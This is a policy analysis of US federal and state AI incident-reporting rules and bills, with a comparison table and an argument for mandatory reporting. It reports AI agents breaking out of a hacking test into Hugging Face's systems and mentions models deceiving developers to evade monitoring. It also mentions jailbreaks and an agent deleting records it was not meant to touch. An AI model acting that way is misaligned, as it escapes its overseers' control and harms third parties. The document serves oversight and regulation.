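These reasons are stronger for ordinary software than for AI models. A bug in OpenSSH will reach the public CVE catalogue whether or not any hospital reports it, but a weakness in a model may never be publicly recorded. If a hospital finds such a weakness in a private test and doesn't report it, other users could get no warning.

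CIRCIA is also unclear about accidents. To count under the law, an incident has to endanger a system or its information "without lawful authority". Suppose a water utility's assistant misreads a software manual and deletes the records that control the pumps. Nobody attacked the utility, and the assistant had permission to delete files. A lawyer could argue that it had no authority to delete those files, but CISA could settle the question in the final rule.

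### AI developers

According to *United States*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, Congress has seen several proposals for mandatory incident reporting and independent audits, but none has become law. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the president. The accord concentrates on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

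Narrower federal duties can still apply to particular products. For example, the maker of an AI system that counts as a medical device must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Reporting malfunctions is a sensible way to catch near misses, but the requirement doesn't extend to a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same bad medical advice.

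### What the bills in Congress would change

The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI models, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in their June draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which don't require any harm. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*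 (2026).

These details may change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

The SAFE AI Act would also make incident reporting mandatory. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes civil penalties for violations but doesn't specify what would trigger a report, when it would be due or who would receive it. The bill's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies may matter more here, because an evaluator on site might hear about an escaped agent without waiting for a report. However, most of the bill's measures would take 18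 months to start.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing would give a regulator strong leverage to get information, but it would also give developers a reason to withhold it, because an embarrassing report could delay a product. Hashim and colleagues compare how the three bills handle testing and licensing but don't describe their reporting clauses.

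The table compares the July FRONTIER Act with two narrower House bills and the state laws. Details of the House bills come from the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Rule or proposal | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
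|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Death, injury or catastrophic harm in most cases; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; urgent notices go to a suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
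| FRONTIER Act, July version | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three without any harm | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Dangerous activity above thresholds that Commerce would set | 7 days from discovery | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies whose systems meet cost and revenue tests | Covered incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

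The two state laws define "incident" more narrowly than the word's ordinary meaning. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank FPF, explains that they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, while the June federal draft did not. The state laws do cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which the draft left out. A developer could therefore have to report a deceptive model only to California, and a theft of model weights that caused no harm only to the federal government.

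The public might not see any of this information. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The July FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large developers and require them to publish their safety frameworks. Customers could learn from these documents how a company planned to handle an incident, but not necessarily whether one had just occurred.

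California's law requires the emergency office to take reports from members of the public as well as from developers. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, so someone who discovers that the hidden line works on a popular assistant would still have to go to the developer or CERT/CC.

### Would these rules have covered the break-in at Hugging Face?

California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it probably didn't clearly require a report. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether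 the incident qualifies as deception under the law.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, has a similar gap. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The exception for testing makes sense when a model misbehaves in a sealed environment, since tests are meant to find bad behaviour, but it should end when the model gets out of that environment.

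Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would require developers to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. They would also have to disclose material safety and security risks, which might include a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used. The framework has no bill text, but it may still matter because Cantwell is the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it in January.

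California's reporting deadline runs from discovery of the incident, and the AI Incident Reporting Act's runs from discovery of dangerous activity. A reporting period that started in July would have begun too late to make use of the early signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May. Regulators could reduce this problem by defining "discovery" as the point when any responsible employee has good reason to suspect an incident.

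### Federal and state rules together

A developer could soon have to report one event to several governments. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act and a version of the FRONTIER Act that kept the 72-hour deadline but left the state laws in place, a serious escape might require reports to Commerce and New York within 72 hours, and to Homeland Security and California within 15 days. Each could ask for different details. Agencies could spare developers most of this work by accepting one form, much as FLARE-AI tries to do for outside researchers.

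The original FRONTIER Act would have solved the problem more drastically by barring states from imposing new substantive duties in areas including incident reporting. The version in Trahan's revised summary would instead keep state laws that protect people better and override weaker ones. That is fairer to states that acted first, but two laws are hard to rank when each is stricter in some respect. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger looks stronger than a 72-hour deadline, but its ordinary 15-day deadline looks weaker. Congress should specify whether courts compare whole laws or individual clauses.

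These bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership next year, wants his bill passed before the deadline. AP notes that President Trump has resisted measures that could slow the industry, so even a Democratic Congress may struggle to turn a reporting bill into law.

### The White House task force

The administration is working on its own standards. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CNA reported that the force's vice chair, Emil Michael, who leads technology work at the Pentagon, described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents at a meeting on 12 November.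 The administration's statement didn't specify what would count as an incident or whether the standards would be binding.

CISA was missing from the public discussions about the White House's AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' concern that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The criticism is persuasive because CISA already receives vulnerability reports from agencies, coordinates fixes with vendors and has spent four years trying to define a reportable incident for CIRCIA. If the task force starts from scratch, a hospital could have to use one definition for its cyber reports while its AI supplier uses another for the same attack. CISA has lost many staff, which may explain why the White House looked elsewhere, but it could still supply the definitions and contacts.

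The task force can also pressure companies without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to internal logs might find incidents that the company had missed or chosen not to disclose. The auditor's contract determines whether anyone outside the company learns of them.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

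The best argument for a legal duty to report is that voluntary reports give a misleading picture. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year and discloses 10, while another has 20 and discloses 16. The second looks worse, although it had a fifth as many incidents and was far more open about them. This gives companies a reason to disclose less. Requiring all developers to report incidents under the same definition would remove most of that disincentive and let a regulator see whether a kind of failure was becoming more frequent.

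Events in 2026 also weaken the case for relying on voluntary reporting. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". In the findings of a frontier AI bill, the Illinois General Assembly similarly described developers' existing reporting as uneven and called for mandatory, standardised reports. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, also wants mandatory incident reporting, so support isn't confined to critics of the industry.

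A reporting duty doesn't guarantee useful reports, however. A company that fears a lawsuit will ask its lawyers to write the report, and they may leave out the guesses about causes that would help other developers most. The SAFE AI Act could increase this fear, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim might then use a developer's prompt and candid account of an escape as evidence against it in court.

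Large fines can have the same effect. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the June federal draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million. Under the draft, a report filed 30 days late could cost a company $30 million. That would get companies to file on time, but a nervous company might also file a vague notice about every minor oddity to avoid being accused of missing one.

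CIRCIA addresses part of this problem well. Once the rule takes effect, litigants won't be able to use an organisation's report as evidence against it, and regulators generally won't be able to punish the organisation on the basis of the report alone. The underlying facts aren't protected, so a victim can still sue using the organisation's ordinary logs and emails. Organisations must also update their first report as they learn more, so the first report can be short and uncertain. A federal AI bill could copy both provisions.

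CIRCIA also shows how hard it can be to define what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology sees the same problem with the term "critical safety incident" and argues that enforcement depends on defining such terms clearly. If Congress leaves the definitions to a new agency, developers' duty to report might not take effect for years. If the statute itself named a few clear triggers, such as a model gaining access to a stranger's computer or someone stealing its weights, reporting could begin while the agency settled the harder cases.

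Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, while pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA. The mandatory notices make crashes hard to hide, and the confidential reports reveal mistakes that investigators would otherwise miss. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a crash is hard to conceal even without a reporting rule, whereas an AI agent's access to someone else's server may leave only a few lines in a log.

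A similar division would probably suit AI. Developers should have to report actual break-ins, thefts of weights and serious injuries, whether or not the model was being tested at the time. Flaws that nobody has exploited are better suited to voluntary reports with legal protection, since they are far more numerous and people often disagree about whether they are flaws. But a short compulsory notice to a coordinator would be worth the trouble for an unexploited flaw that could cause great harm and also affects other developers' models.

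There is little evidence yet on how AI companies behave under a reporting duty. California's first summary, due in 2027, could show how many incidents developers reported in the law's first year. A very low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that serious incidents are rare, companies are reading the law's definition of an incident narrowly, or the definition excludes most of what goes wrong.
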